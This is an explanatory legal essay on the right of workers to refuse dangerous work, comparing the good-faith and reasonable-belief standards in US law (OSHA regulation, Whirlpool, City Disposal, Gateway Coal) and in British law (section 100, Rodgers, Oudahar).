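# Reasonable good-faith belief as the legal standard for refusing dangerous work

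## How the right to refuse dangerous work arose and what it covers

The right to refuse dangerous work protects workers from punishment for declining a task they believe to be dangerous. It is an exception to employers' ordinary power to discipline people who disobey instructions. Laws that grant the right rarely require the worker to prove that the danger was real, since proof might not exist until an accident happens. Most require good faith, meaning that the worker honestly believes the task is dangerous and refuses for that reason, not for some other purpose. They also require the belief to be reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information could hold it, even if it later proves wrong. Many also require the danger to be serious and imminent.

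In the United States, the federal right rests on the Occupational Safety and Health Act. President Nixon signed it on 29 December 1970, after a legislative fight that began in 1968, as MacLaury recounts in *The Job Safety Law of 1970*. Industrial accidents were then killing about 14,500 people a year, according to *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (1979), a note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects workplaces under the Act and investigates complaints of retaliation, meaning dismissal, discipline or other harm to a worker because of a protected act. Section 11(c) forbids retaliation against employees who complain, testify or exercise "any right afforded by this Act". The Act does not mention a right to refuse work, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld one in *Whirlpool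 Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

### The screen at Marion

Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts around the building. The company had hung a wire-mesh screen on iron frames about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell off. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week on the screen, clearing away fallen parts and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the frames, but sometimes they had to step onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through it, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Workers complained to their foremen. In 1973 the company began to install heavier mesh.

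On 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker fell to his death through a part of the screen that Whirlpool had not yet replaced. OSHA cited the company and proposed a $600 penalty. Whirlpool made some repairs and forbade maintenance workers to step on the mesh or the frames. Instead, they had to stand on mobile platforms and pull the parts out with hooks, which was slower and more awkward.

Two of the maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, thought the screen was still unsafe. On 7 July they told the maintenance superintendent, who disagreed but let them go over the screen with their foreman and point out the bad places. Still unsatisfied, they asked the plant's safety director on 9 July how to reach the local OSHA office. The director told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number. According to Judge Damon Keith's appeals court ruling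 in the case, *Marshall v. Whirlpool Corporation* (1979), the director also took down their names and clock numbers. Deemer spoke to an OSHA official about the screen that same day, but the record gives no further details of the call.

The next night the two men reported for their shift at 10:45. The foreman walked along some of the frames, then told them to do their usual work on a section of the old mesh, apparently in breach of the company's own ban. They refused. The foreman sent them to the personnel office, which ordered them to punch out without pay for the remaining six hours. The company later put written reprimands in their files. Both men seem to have gone back to work the next day without further trouble.

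A little over a month later, the Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool on the men's behalf, asking a federal court to make the company remove the reprimands and pay them for the six hours. The trial judge found that the danger was real and that the men had genuinely feared it, had acted in good faith, and had no realistic alternative to refusing. But the judge denied them any remedy because the case depended on a regulation that the Secretary had issued under the Act, and in the judge's view the Act did not allow it.

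### The five conditions

The regulation is section 1977.12(b) of title 29 of the *Code of Federal Regulations* (29 CFR 1977.12(b)). Under its first paragraph, the Act generally gives employees no right to walk off a job because conditions may be unsafe. Employers will normally correct a hazard once they hear of it, and a worker whose employer does not can ask for an inspection. The next paragraph, (b)(2), makes an exception for a worker who has to choose between not doing the task and facing death or serious injury. The current text in *29 CFR Part 1977* matches the version that the Supreme Court quoted in 1980.

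MaryAnn Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators and the managers of its whistleblower programme, set out the exception as five conditions:

1. The worker has a reasonable apprehension of death or serious injury.
2. The worker refuses in good faith.
3. The worker has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the regular enforcement channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
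5. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and has not obtained a correction.

According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2019), a refusal must meet all five conditions. If it does, it is protected, and punishing the worker for it is unlawful.

Under the "no reasonable alternative" condition, an alternative can be a different task or a safer way the worker could easily have done the same task. Garrahan wrote partly because of trouble with the condition about time. Investigators had been rejecting complaints simply because the worker had not called OSHA. One complaint came from a pipefitter who was welding inside a building when the power went out. He stopped work and eventually left the site in the dark, and the investigators held the missing call against him, although he could not have known that the lights would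 fail. Another came from a labourer who refused to drive a forklift because, he said, he had never been trained. He lost his job about ten minutes later. Garrahan's test is whether the worker had a period in which they could reasonably have contacted OSHA and did not.

Deemer and Cornwell easily meet most of the conditions. They had complained to two managers in the three days before the refusal, and a colleague had died doing the same kind of work less than two weeks earlier. The time condition is harder to meet, because Deemer had reached OSHA the day before. The best answer is probably that the danger they refused came from the order itself. After the company's ban they had little reason to expect anyone to send them back onto the old mesh, and the order came late at night. Keith treated whether an inspector was available at that hour as a question of fact for the trial judge, who had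 already held that the regulation justified the refusal. Whirlpool did not contest that point in the Supreme Court, so the Court ruled only on whether the Secretary could lawfully have written the five conditions, not on whether these two men met them.

### Why the Court upheld a right that the Act does not state

Lower courts had split over the regulation. The leading decision against it concerned Jimmy Simpson, an ironworker who joined steel beams on tall buildings. According to the Secretary, whose account the court had to accept as true at that stage, Simpson was working 150 feet up when the wind became dangerous. He and the rest of the crew came down. A foreman ordered them back, Simpson refused, and Daniel Construction fired him. In *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc*, Judge Charles Clark (1977) held for the majority that the Act did not protect him.

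Clark's argument began with the procedure that Congress did write. A worker who fears an imminent danger can notify the Secretary. Before anyone can halt the work, four separate judgments have to line up:

- the Secretary finds reasonable grounds in the worker's notice;
- an inspector concludes that ordinary enforcement would be too slow;
- the Secretary agrees and goes to court;
- a federal judge finds that the danger calls for an injunction.

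The worker does not decide at any point. In Clark's view, a regulation that let workers decide for themselves would bypass all of these checks.

This leaves the worker unprotected in the meantime. Judge Wisdom, dissenting in Simpson's case, pointed out that Simpson would have had to stay on the steel, however strong the wind grew, until a court issued its order, or else lose his job. Keith used hypothetical cases to show how odd this gap was. An employer cannot fire a worker for leaving the danger to telephone OSHA, because the Act grants the right to make that call. Without the regulation, however, the employer apparently could fire a worker who made the call and then refused to go back until the inspector arrived, so protection would depend on whether the worker knew to keep looking for an inspector.

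The Supreme Court took much the same view. Justice Stewart's opinion accepted that the Act's own procedure would be enough in most situations and that cases like this one would be rare. The Act did not require the few workers who faced the dilemma to rely on that procedure at the risk of their lives, but it did not explicitly excuse them either. The Secretary had filled this gap with a rule, and the courts owed the rule deference so long as it was a reasoned and supportable reading of the Act. Stewart thought it clearly was. Congress had passed the Act to prevent deaths. It had also placed on every employer a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and inspectors cannot be in every workplace around the clock to enforce it.

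That left the legislative history, on which Whirlpool mainly relied. In 1970 Congress had turned down two proposals that looked rather like the regulation.

Opponents used the name "strike with pay" for a provision on toxic substances in a bill by Representative Daniels of New Jersey. It would have let employers or workers ask the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare whether a substance at their workplace was harmful. If the department found that it was, the employer would have had 60 days to act. After that, an employer who had not given workers the necessary warnings and protective equipment would have had to let them stay away from the substance on full pay. Daniels eventually offered to replace the provision with a right for workers to request an immediate inspection, but the House chose a rival bill that contained neither. The Senate's bill included the inspection right, which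 is now in the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

The other proposal would have let Labor Department officials shut down all or part of a plant in an emergency without first going to a judge. Daniels's bill allowed such orders to last five days, and the Senate passed a version with a 72-hour limit. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills removed the proposal.

Clark concluded from these events that Congress had decided against giving workers such a power. Congress had feared that workers would use walkouts to harass employers, had given them inspections instead, and had refused to let even trained inspectors stop work on their own judgment. The Supreme Court answered that neither proposal resembled the regulation closely enough. "Strike with pay" would have taken at least 60 days to take effect, so it did not address sudden mortal danger, and its opponents objected to the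 pay. They can hardly have objected to unpaid safety walkouts as such, because federal labour law already protected some of them. Workers could strike together over safety, and stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" did not count as a strike. The shutdown power had worried Congress because government officials might damage a business without a judge's approval and be drawn into labour disputes, and neither concern applies to a worker who refuses a dangerous task.

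The Court answered the argument about shutdowns better than the one about "strike with pay". Clark's point on the latter is harder to dismiss, because Daniels explicitly told the House that the inspection right was being added "instead of" the provision for absent workers. Still, everyone in that debate was talking about paid absence. Perhaps the fairest reading is that Congress never decided on unpaid refusal, in which case deference to the Secretary settles the matter. This gives the American right a weaker legal basis than many workers might assume. Congress wrote nothing specific about refusing work, so the right rests on an agency's interpretation of a general phrase, which the Supreme Court found permissible.

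### What the ruling did not give

The Court stressed the regulation's limits to show how much it differed from the shutdown power. Employees who refuse work can neither order the employer to correct the hazard nor clear other people out of the dangerous area. Whirlpool could have sent two other men onto the screen that same night, and the regulation would have given Deemer and Cornwell no power to stop it.

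The other limit is that anyone who relies on the regulation "runs the risk of discharge or reprimand" if a court later finds that the refusal was unreasonable or in bad faith. The worker has to decide on the spot, but the court judges that decision much later. Keith noted that the employer may still dismiss the worker, who then loses the wages and perhaps seniority and pension rights. The worker gets relief only if the Secretary decides to sue and then proves the conditions before a federal judge.

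A worker who wins a refusal case may still not be paid for the hours away from the task. The regulation does not require employers to pay people who refuse, and the Court used this to distinguish it from "strike with pay". Mounts reported in *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), a review of the term's decisions for the *Monthly Labor Review*, that employers have no obligation to pay for refused time, but the Court was a little more careful. It said an employer discriminates by treating a worker less favourably than others in a similar position. The reprimands clearly met that description, and the Court expressly left the trial judge to decide whether docking the six hours' pay did too.

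### Refusing, stopping a job and reporting a danger

The law treats reporting a danger differently from refusing to do a task. Deemer and Cornwell reported a danger to someone who could do something about it on 7 and 9 July 1974, and refused to do a task on 10 July.

The law protects reporting a hazard much more broadly than refusing to work. Section 11(c) covers complaints to OSHA, and under the Code of Federal Regulations it also covers good-faith complaints to the employer. The hazard need not be deadly or urgent, but the complaint must concern conditions at the workplace, not just general public safety. Garrahan describes a solid-waste labourer whose hands became infected because, he said, the agency that employed him had given him the wrong protective equipment. He complained, complained again when the agency sent him back to the same site, and was fired for insubordination. His refusal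 probably did not meet the five conditions, but his complaints were still protected, and OSHA should have investigated whether they were the real reason for his dismissal.

Reporting a danger does not give a worker the right to leave, and OSHA's public guidance, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, tells workers not to walk off a site merely because they have filed a complaint. Some safety-related refusals are also unprotected. For example, under a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee refusal to comply with safety rules* (1973), an employer can discipline a worker who refuses to wear a required hard hat.

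The power to halt a job for everyone on it, usually called stop-work authority, goes further than either. It may come from a legal rule or from company policy. When Simpson would not go back up the steel, he was refusing work only for himself. With stop-work authority, he could have kept the whole crew on the ground until the wind dropped, whatever the foreman wanted. The American regulation does not give workers this power, though many company stop-work programmes do.

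### Honest belief, reasonable belief and actual danger

A worker's belief that a job is dangerous can be honest but unreasonable, or reasonable but mistaken. Suppose a worker refuses to go near a boiler because its pressure gauge reads far into the red, but the gauge turns out to be broken and the boiler is fine. The worker's belief was honest and reasonable, though false. A second worker sees a normal reading but stays away because of a bad dream about explosions. The fear may be sincere, but few people would call it reasonable. A third worker sees the needle in the red and doesn't believe there is any danger, but uses the reading as an excuse to get the afternoon off. This worker has not refused in good faith, even if the boiler really is about to burst.

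If the other conditions hold, the American regulation protects the worker with the broken gauge but not the other two. Section 100 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which makes dismissal for certain safety-related acts automatically unfair, also relies on reasonable belief. A law could instead protect only workers who turn out to be right about the danger. A federal court in Pennsylvania seems to have applied that test in 1976, in the case of a man who had refused to work on a crane. The *Washington University Law Quarterly* note interprets the decision as recognising a right to refuse work that was "unsafe in fact". Under such a test, the worker with the broken gauge would not be protected, however sensible the refusal looked at the time, and anyone who wanted to be sure of protection would first have to find out whether the boiler was sound. The men at Marion would have passed either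 test, because the trial judge had found the danger on the screen to be real.

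## What a worker must believe, and how reasonable the belief must be

The worker with the broken pressure gauge would keep the job under some laws and lose it under others. In the United States, what a refusing worker must show depends a good deal on what the workers have already promised. Labour law requires the least from a group that walks out with no union contract, more from one worker who refuses alone, and the most from a union that has agreed to take its disputes to an arbitrator instead of striking. The reasonable belief tests in the *Whirlpool* regulation and Britain's section 100 fall between these extremes.

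### Walking out as a group

The least demanding test comes from Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives employees the right to take part in "concerted activities" (roughly, those done together) for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they face danger. An employer who fires people for this commits an unfair labour practice, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order the employer to take them back and make up their lost pay.

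The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). On 5 January 1959 the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit (about −12°C). The company's machine shop had no insulation, and the oil furnace that supplied most of its heat had broken down overnight. The eight machinists on the day shift had no union. Their foreman, Jarvis, saw some of them huddling outside his office window and remarked that if they "had any guts at all, they would go home". Caron, one of the machinists, told the others what Jarvis had said. Jarvis talked one man into staying, but the other seven left minutes after the starting buzzer. By nine o'clock the company's president had ordered them fired.

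The company argued that the men had never made a demand it could have granted, that a plant rule forbade them to leave without the foreman's permission, and that it was already repairing the furnace. The Court rejected these arguments. Justice Black wrote that the repairs might at most show the walkout to be "unnecessary and unwise", and that the reasonableness of a decision to act together has no bearing on whether a labour dispute exists. He also thought that leaving was perfectly reasonable that day, so the Court did not have to protect a foolish walkout. At least one lower court has applied the broader statement literally. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Jasper Seating Co., Inc* (1988), the employer objected that two workers had walked out over an unreasonable request and that most of their colleagues opposed them, but the Seventh Circuit said it could dispose of both points quickly.

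Workers who rely on section 7 therefore have to show that they acted together and that their grievance concerned their working conditions, but they do not need thermometer readings or an expert. In Washington Aluminum, the Board relied on testimony about earlier complaints to the foreman and on one machinist's recollection that the men hoped to "get some heat brought into the plant that way". It was enough that the men were miserably cold, even if they did not fear injury. Section 7 does not cover group action that is unlawful, violent, "indefensible" in its disloyalty or in breach of contract. Many union contracts include a promise not to strike, so the breach-of-contract exception excludes a lot of safety walkouts.

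### One driver and one truck

A worker who refuses alone has more to prove. James Brown drove a garbage truck in Detroit for City Disposal Systems, under a Teamsters union contract. On Saturday 12 May 1979, another of the company's trucks, number 244, nearly hit his at a landfill because its brakes had failed. Brown and the other driver took truck 244 to the company's mechanics, who agreed to fix it. On Monday Brown's own truck broke down, and a supervisor told him to take truck 244 instead. Brown refused, saying a leaking grease seal, or something like it, was affecting the brakes. A second supervisor replied that half the trucks had problems and that the company could not do business if it tried to fix them all. Brown asked whether the supervisor was going to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men" and went home. The company fired him that day, and his union saw no merit in his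 grievance and declined to pursue it.

In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a worker can engage in concerted activity alone by asserting a right under a union contract. The contract in that case allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles "unless such refusal is unjustified". The whole workforce bargained for that right, so a worker who asserts it is in that sense acting with them. He must honestly and reasonably believe that the contract excuses him from the task, but he need not mention the contract or be correct. Justice Brennan compared the refusal to filing a formal grievance, which counts as concerted activity whether or not the grievance has merit.

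The Court left open whether the Act protected Brown's refusal. The contract might have allowed drivers to refuse only trucks that were actually unsafe, in which case Brown could have lost his job over a reasonable mistake. The Sixth Circuit settled this in his favour in *City Disposal Systems Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985), based on the wording of the contract. Drivers could refuse "unless" the refusal was unjustified, and the company could not send out a truck that a driver had reported until its mechanics had approved it. So once someone had reported truck 244, the company had to show that it was safe.

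The Sixth Circuit described the belief test as "neither wholly subjective nor wholly objective". To decide whether Brown's belief was reasonable, the judges looked at what he knew on Monday morning:

- truck 244 had nearly hit him less than 48 hours earlier;
- the mechanics had such a backlog that they could not get to his own truck that day;
- when he raised the brakes, the supervisor did not tell him that anyone had fixed them.

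To decide whether Brown's belief was honest, the judges looked at what he had said to the two supervisors and at the grievance he wrote the next day. Against this, the mechanics had said they would do the repair over the weekend, Brown never tried the truck out, and another driver used it for the rest of Monday without trouble. Brown may also have preferred his usual truck because it was more profitable. The judges said that the belief had to be "reasonable, not correct", and that a possible second motive did not undermine the finding that he was honest. But they were only checking that the Board had enough evidence for its findings, so a different Board might lawfully have decided against him on much the same facts.

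Justice O'Connor, dissenting in the Supreme Court, thought the ruling could turn every contract claim into a case for the Board, although Congress had decided not to have the Board enforce contracts. Bethel (1986), in *Recent Labor Law Decisions of the Supreme Court*, made a similar criticism. He would have protected only Brown's access to the grievance procedure, but Brown would then have had to drive the truck while he waited. Bethel's other complaint, about workers without a union contract, seems stronger. In 1984 the Board also ruled, in *Meyers Industries*, that these workers engage in concerted activity only if they act with other employees or on their authority. Section 7 therefore doesn't protect the lone worker without a union, who needs it most and has to rely on the safety regulation and its five conditions.

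### Reasonable belief in British law

In Britain the belief test is in the statute itself. Section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists the acts it protects, and three of them concern ordinary employees:

- Subsection (1)(c) covers an employee who, by reasonable means, tells the employer about something at work that the employee reasonably believes could harm health or safety. It applies where there is no safety representative or committee, or where it is not practicable to go through them.
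- Subsection (1)(d) covers an employee who leaves the workplace, or a dangerous part of it, or refuses to return while the danger lasts. The employee must reasonably believe the danger to be serious and imminent, and must not have been in a position to avert it.
- Subsection (1)(e) covers an employee who faces such a danger and takes "appropriate steps" to protect himself or other people.

An employee can bring these claims from the start of the job, whereas an ordinary unfair dismissal claim requires a minimum length of service. Darren Rodgers needed this exception because he had worked as a laser cutter in Leeds for only about ten months when his employer dismissed him in April 2020. His case became the first about Covid and section 100 to reach the Court of Appeal.

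#### Rodgers and the danger "all around"

The first national lockdown began on 23 March 2020. People could still travel to jobs they could not do from home, and Leeds Laser Cutting stayed open. An outside professional had assessed the risk of infection there. The building was about half the size of a football pitch, and five people usually worked in it. The company had masks available and reminded staff to wash their hands and keep their distance. Workers tended to ignore the advice not to gather during breaks.

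Rodgers worked for the rest of that week and left on Friday without saying he would not be back. On Sunday he texted his manager that he had to stay off "until the lockdown has eased", because one of his children had sickle cell anaemia and the other was seven months old. The manager replied, "ok mate, look after yourselves". Neither side contacted the other again for almost four weeks, and then Rodgers heard that he had lost his job.

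He lost his case in the employment tribunal, and again in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law. In the Court of Appeal's *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), Lord Justice Underhill set out five questions for a tribunal to ask under subsection (1)(d):

1. Did the employee believe that there was a serious and imminent danger at the workplace?
2. If so, was the belief reasonable?
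3. If so, could the employee reasonably have averted the danger?
4. If not, did the employee leave or stay away because of it?
5. If so, was that the main reason for the dismissal?

Rodgers failed on the first question. The tribunal accepted that he was very worried about the virus and believed there was serious and imminent danger "all around", but not that he believed this about the workplace. He had come in all week without making any real complaint, and he told the tribunal it was "not hard" to keep his distance there. On the Monday, while he was meant to be isolating on the health service's instructions, he drove a friend with a broken leg to hospital, and at some point during the pandemic he worked in a pub. His text did not mention conditions at work or any change there that would make him return.

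Underhill said that if an employee reasonably believes there is a serious and imminent danger at work, it makes no difference that the same danger is present on the bus or in the supermarket. But the employee must still believe that the danger is present at work, and the tribunal had found that Rodgers did not. Underhill admitted that this was puzzling, because the tribunal never explained why a man with a genuine fear for his children had stayed at home. But Rodgers's lawyers had argued only that the tribunal misunderstood the law. They had not challenged its finding about what he believed, so the Court of Appeal could not overturn it.

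Underhill thought the claim would have failed at the second question anyway, given the size of the building, the few people in it and the precautions. The Health Secretary's formal declaration that the virus was a "serious and imminent threat to public health" did not help Rodgers, because it concerned the whole country and section 100 is about what an employee believed about their workplace. The tribunal hinted that Rodgers might have won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim if he had worked there long enough to bring one, which did not surprise Underhill.

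#### The harmless green gas

Subsection (1)(d) opens with the words "in circumstances of danger which the employee reasonably believed to be serious and imminent". Read literally, this requires a real danger, and the employee's belief matters only to whether that danger is serious and imminent. Judge Stacey suggested this reading at a 2018 preliminary hearing in *Hamilton v Solomon and Wu*. It would leave the worker with the broken gauge unprotected.

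In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Ltd* (2022), Judge Tayler tested the literal reading on an imaginary case. Employees see a green gas escaping at work and leave because it looks dangerous, not knowing that it is harmless. Their employer dismisses them for leaving. Tayler thought it would be surprising if the law protected a reasonable mistake about how serious a danger was but not a reasonable mistake about whether it existed. Underhill agreed, and said that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough. Neither judge needed the point to decide the case, since nobody doubted that Covid was a real danger, so a later court could still take the other view. Tayler also doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because even a harmless gas might cause a panic, which would itself be dangerous.

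#### The chef and the exposed wires

A reasonable employee and a reasonable employer can disagree about whether something is dangerous. In *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided whose view counts. Khaled Oudahar was a chef at a London health club. One morning in November 2008, while maintenance work in the kitchen was unfinished, his manager asked him three times to mop the floor behind the fryers, and he refused each time. He later explained that wires were hanging out of the wall and that Killingley, the maintenance manager, had told him to be careful with the wires and the water. Killingley told the company that the area was safe and that Oudahar had not said he was in danger. The manager who held the disciplinary hearing believed Killingley and dismissed Oudahar, partly for disobedience and partly over food hygiene.

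The employment tribunal rejected his claim. The company had investigated and honestly concluded that there was no safety issue, so the tribunal considered that the company had dismissed him for disobeying a reasonable instruction. It therefore never decided whether he had really refused because of the wires.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this approach. A tribunal must first decide whether the employee reasonably believed there was a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps. It must then decide whether those steps were the main reason for the dismissal. The employer's opinion about the danger is irrelevant, because section 100 is concerned with the employee's state of mind, and the law would give employees little protection if an employer could defeat it just by disagreeing. If the employee's disobedience was a protected step, firing them for it is unfair even if the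 employer would have fired anyone who disobeyed, whatever their reason.

So an employer can investigate, reach an honest conclusion and still lose. Without this rule, which may seem harsh, a worker would have to convince the people he had just disobeyed. Oudahar's case went back to the same tribunal, which still had to decide what he had believed and whether that belief was reasonable.

#### Appropriate steps and negligent ones

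Oudahar relied on subsection (1)(e), since he had refused one task and had not left the building. Under section 100(2), whether a step of that kind was appropriate depends on all the circumstances, including the employee's knowledge and "the facilities and advice available to him at the time". A gas engineer and a new cleaner could respond differently to the same gas leak and both act appropriately. Advice can count for or against the employee. Killingley's warning about the wires, if he gave one, makes Oudahar's refusal look sensible. The refusal would look much less sensible if Killingley had told him that morning that he had made the wires safe.

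Section 100(3) gives the employer a defence if it shows that the step was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed the employee for taking it. Suppose a worker sees the green gas and cuts the power to the whole building without reading the label on the switch, which turns off the fans that were clearing the gas. Even if the worker honestly and reasonably feared the gas, the employer could argue that the response was negligent enough to justify dismissal, but proving that the gas was harmless would not be a defence.

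The negligence defence does not apply to an employee who simply leaves. That employee must instead satisfy Underhill's third question, about averting the danger. Tayler pointed out that if leaving also counted as a "step" under (1)(e), an employee who could easily have dealt with the danger might avoid that question. Both sides in *Rodgers* accepted that leaving falls only under (1)(d).

### Objective evidence in the coal mine

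American law is stricter when a union has promised not to strike. Early on 15 April 1971, a worker at the Gateway coal mine in Pennsylvania noticed that the air was barely moving. A foreman measured 11,000 cubic feet a minute instead of the usual 28,000. Part of the ventilation system had collapsed. The flow was still above the legal minimum, but weak airflow lets coal dust and flammable gas build up. The company evacuated the mine until it had made repairs. Two days later, inspectors found that three foremen had recorded normal airflow that morning for checks supposedly made after the collapse.

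The company suspended two of the foremen at once, and the third after about 200 miners voted not to work alongside any of them. At the end of May, the company decided to bring two of the foremen back while criminal charges were still pending. The miners on all three shifts went on strike, and the union refused to arbitrate. The two foremen later pleaded no contest and paid fines of $200 each.

In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), the union's contract required arbitration, which courts treat as an implied promise not to strike. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 makes an exception for good-faith stoppages over "abnormally dangerous conditions", and the appeals court held that honest fear was enough to qualify. In the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Powell agreed that workers who stop solely to protect themselves from immediate danger do not break a no-strike promise,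 but he required the union to produce "ascertainable, objective evidence" for its conclusion that an abnormally dangerous condition exists.

Powell gave no example of sufficient evidence, but he distinguished an identifiable, present threat from "a generalized doubt in the competence and integrity of company supervisors". The airflow reading on the morning of the collapse would presumably have been enough. By June the air was flowing normally again, and the union could point only to the foremen's past conduct. Powell doubted that this was sufficient but did not decide, because the trial judge had ordered the company to keep the two foremen suspended until an arbitrator ruled. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, thought the majority had given too little weight to good evidence. Federal officials had classified the mine as "especially hazardous", and a year earlier Congress had heard complaints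 that its supervisors were "not testing for gas".

The miners might have done better in Britain. Tayler quoted the Employment Appeal Tribunal's earlier decision in *Harvest Press v McCaffrey* (1999), which accepted that an untrained or reckless colleague, or the absence of a foreman with safety duties, can make a workplace dangerous. A tribunal would have asked whether the miners reasonably feared working under men who had faked safety records, though the union would also have had to show that the danger was imminent. American miners who refuse a particular task can now use a similar test under federal mine safety law. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) asks whether they had a "good faith, reasonable belief" in a hazard. In a case against Consolidation Coal, it overturned a judge's ruling that three miners no longer held that belief when they refused to work.

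### The green gas under each test

Suppose a harmless gas escapes in two workplaces. In the first, nobody there could have known it was harmless. In the second, the workers have read on a notice that the gas is harmless, but they panic anyway. Their fear is honest but probably not reasonable.

| Test | Protection if nobody could have known? | Protection if the workers had read the notice? |
|---|---|---|
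| Group protest, with no promise not to strike | Yes | Probably |
| Honest belief alone | Yes | Yes |
| Lone refusal under a union contract | Yes, unless the contract covers only real dangers | No |
| US safety regulation | Yes, if the other conditions hold | No |
| Section 100(1)(d), as Underhill reads it | Yes, if they could not avert the danger | No |
| Objective evidence, where a union has promised not to strike | Probably | No |
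| Danger in fact | No | No |

In the first line, the workers walk out together in protest over the leak. The Eighth Circuit protected a walkout of this kind, over ammonia fumes, in *NLRB v. Tamara Foods, Inc*. Oddly, two nonunion workers who walk out together may be protected even if their fear is unreasonable, while one who flees alone gets no protection from section 7, even if the gas turns out to be poisonous.

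The result is least certain under the objective evidence test. A green cloud that the whole shift can see is surely objective evidence of something, but Powell also wrote about evidence that dangerous conditions "actually obtain", and a harmless gas creates none unless people panic. The union probably needs evidence rather than proof, since Powell asked only for evidence "supporting its conclusion".

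The evidence test would matter more if one worker saw a wisp of green gas that cleared before anyone else arrived. A tribunal applying a reasonable belief test could believe the worker, but a union relying on section 502 would have almost no evidence to show a court.

### Should honest belief be enough?

The case for an honest belief test is that workers often have to decide within minutes and without instruments, while the employer has the maintenance records and knows what is in the pipes. The appeals court in the Gateway case added that people do not normally let someone else decide whether they should risk their lives: "The arbitrator is not staking his life on his impartial decision." The U.S. Supreme Court replied that without arbitration the result would depend on which side was economically stronger, which is no better for safety. That is a good answer for a strike that has lasted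 a week, but it offers little help in the first ten minutes of a gas leak, when no arbitrator is available.

The main argument for requiring objective evidence is that workers could otherwise abuse the right to refuse. Judge Rosenn, who dissented in the appeals court, feared that employees could call any colleague a safety risk and walk out, with no review by a court or arbitrator. Each worker would be at the mercy of the "attitudes, fancies and whims" of the others. Powell thought that courts would have to guess at motives. A walkout also loses the employer production, even though it accepted arbitration partly in return for a promise of no strikes.

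Rosenn's argument is convincing against a test of honest belief alone, but much weaker against a test that also requires the belief to be reasonable. The tribunal in *Rodgers* could compare what the worker said with what he had done that week, so it did not have to guess at his motives. The Sixth Circuit likewise checked Brown's story against what he knew about the truck. Courts can also face long arguments under an evidence requirement. Employees of TNS, a company in Tennessee, took action over dangerous conditions in 1981, and the Sixth Circuit was still considering their rights under section 502 in 2002, in *TNS, Inc. v. NLRB*.

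Accidents, like refusals, stop work. *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* cites figures in the congressional record for 1970 that put the work lost to industrial accidents at ten times the work lost to strikes. These figures do not show how many accidents refusals would prevent, but they do suggest that work lost to accidents should be counted as well as work lost to refusals.

Like the evidence test, a reasonable belief test is weak when the employer controls the information that would make a fear reasonable. At Gateway, miners who checked the foremen's records would have found nothing wrong, because the records were false. The miners learned of the collapse only because one worker noticed the weak airflow and one foreman measured it honestly.

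Brown's contract dealt with this problem quite well. He needed a specific reason to think that truck 244 was unsafe, and someone had to report the defect. The company then had to show that its mechanics had approved the truck. This requirement need not stop work for long when the equipment is sound. If the mechanics had fixed the brakes over the weekend, a supervisor could have told Brown on Monday morning, and he would have had little reason left to refuse.

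## How serious and how near the danger must be, and who must be at risk

OSHA gives workers and its own investigators different standards for how near a danger must be. Its public page says that a worker who refuses in good faith must genuinely believe that "an imminent danger exists". The desk aid attached to Garrahan's 2016 memorandum tells investigators to check whether the fear of death or serious injury was reasonable, and adds that the risk "need not be 'imminent.'"

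The desk aid is closer to the regulation, which does not use the word "imminent" in its exception for refusals. The public page may have taken it from *Whirlpool*, where Justice Stewart described a worker facing "an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury". In practice the two versions differ less than they seem to, because the regulation also requires that there be too little time to remove the danger through an inspection or other official enforcement. It sets no fixed time limit, so the test is whether the harm could happen before an inspector arrives.

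If a fraying crane cable is certain to hold until Friday and an inspector can deal with it on Wednesday, the worker should call the inspector and has no right to refuse yet. If nobody can come until the following week, the worker has a much better case for refusing, even though the cable is in the same condition. In practice, nobody can be certain how long a fraying cable will hold. One that will probably last until Friday might snap this afternoon, and a reasonable fear of that should be enough to justify refusing. A worker who had read only the public page might stay under the cable for longer than the law requires.

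OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, a summary of several laws that the agency enforces, also treats the time condition as met if an inspection has already taken place. This presumably helps a worker who still faces the danger after the inspection. But the hazard must be serious, however little time there is. If a chemical will give the worker a mild rash within ten minutes, the harm is near enough but not serious enough.

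### Serious and imminent, or serious or imminent

Some laws require the danger to be near as well as serious. In Britain, an employee who leaves work because of danger must reasonably believe it to be "serious and imminent" to be protected by the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The Act doesn't define "imminent" in hours or days, or by whether an inspector could arrive in time. The same requirement applies to an employee who takes protective steps. An employee who only raises a problem with the employer under section 100(1)(c) needs to believe that it is "harmful or potentially harmful", whenever the harm might come.

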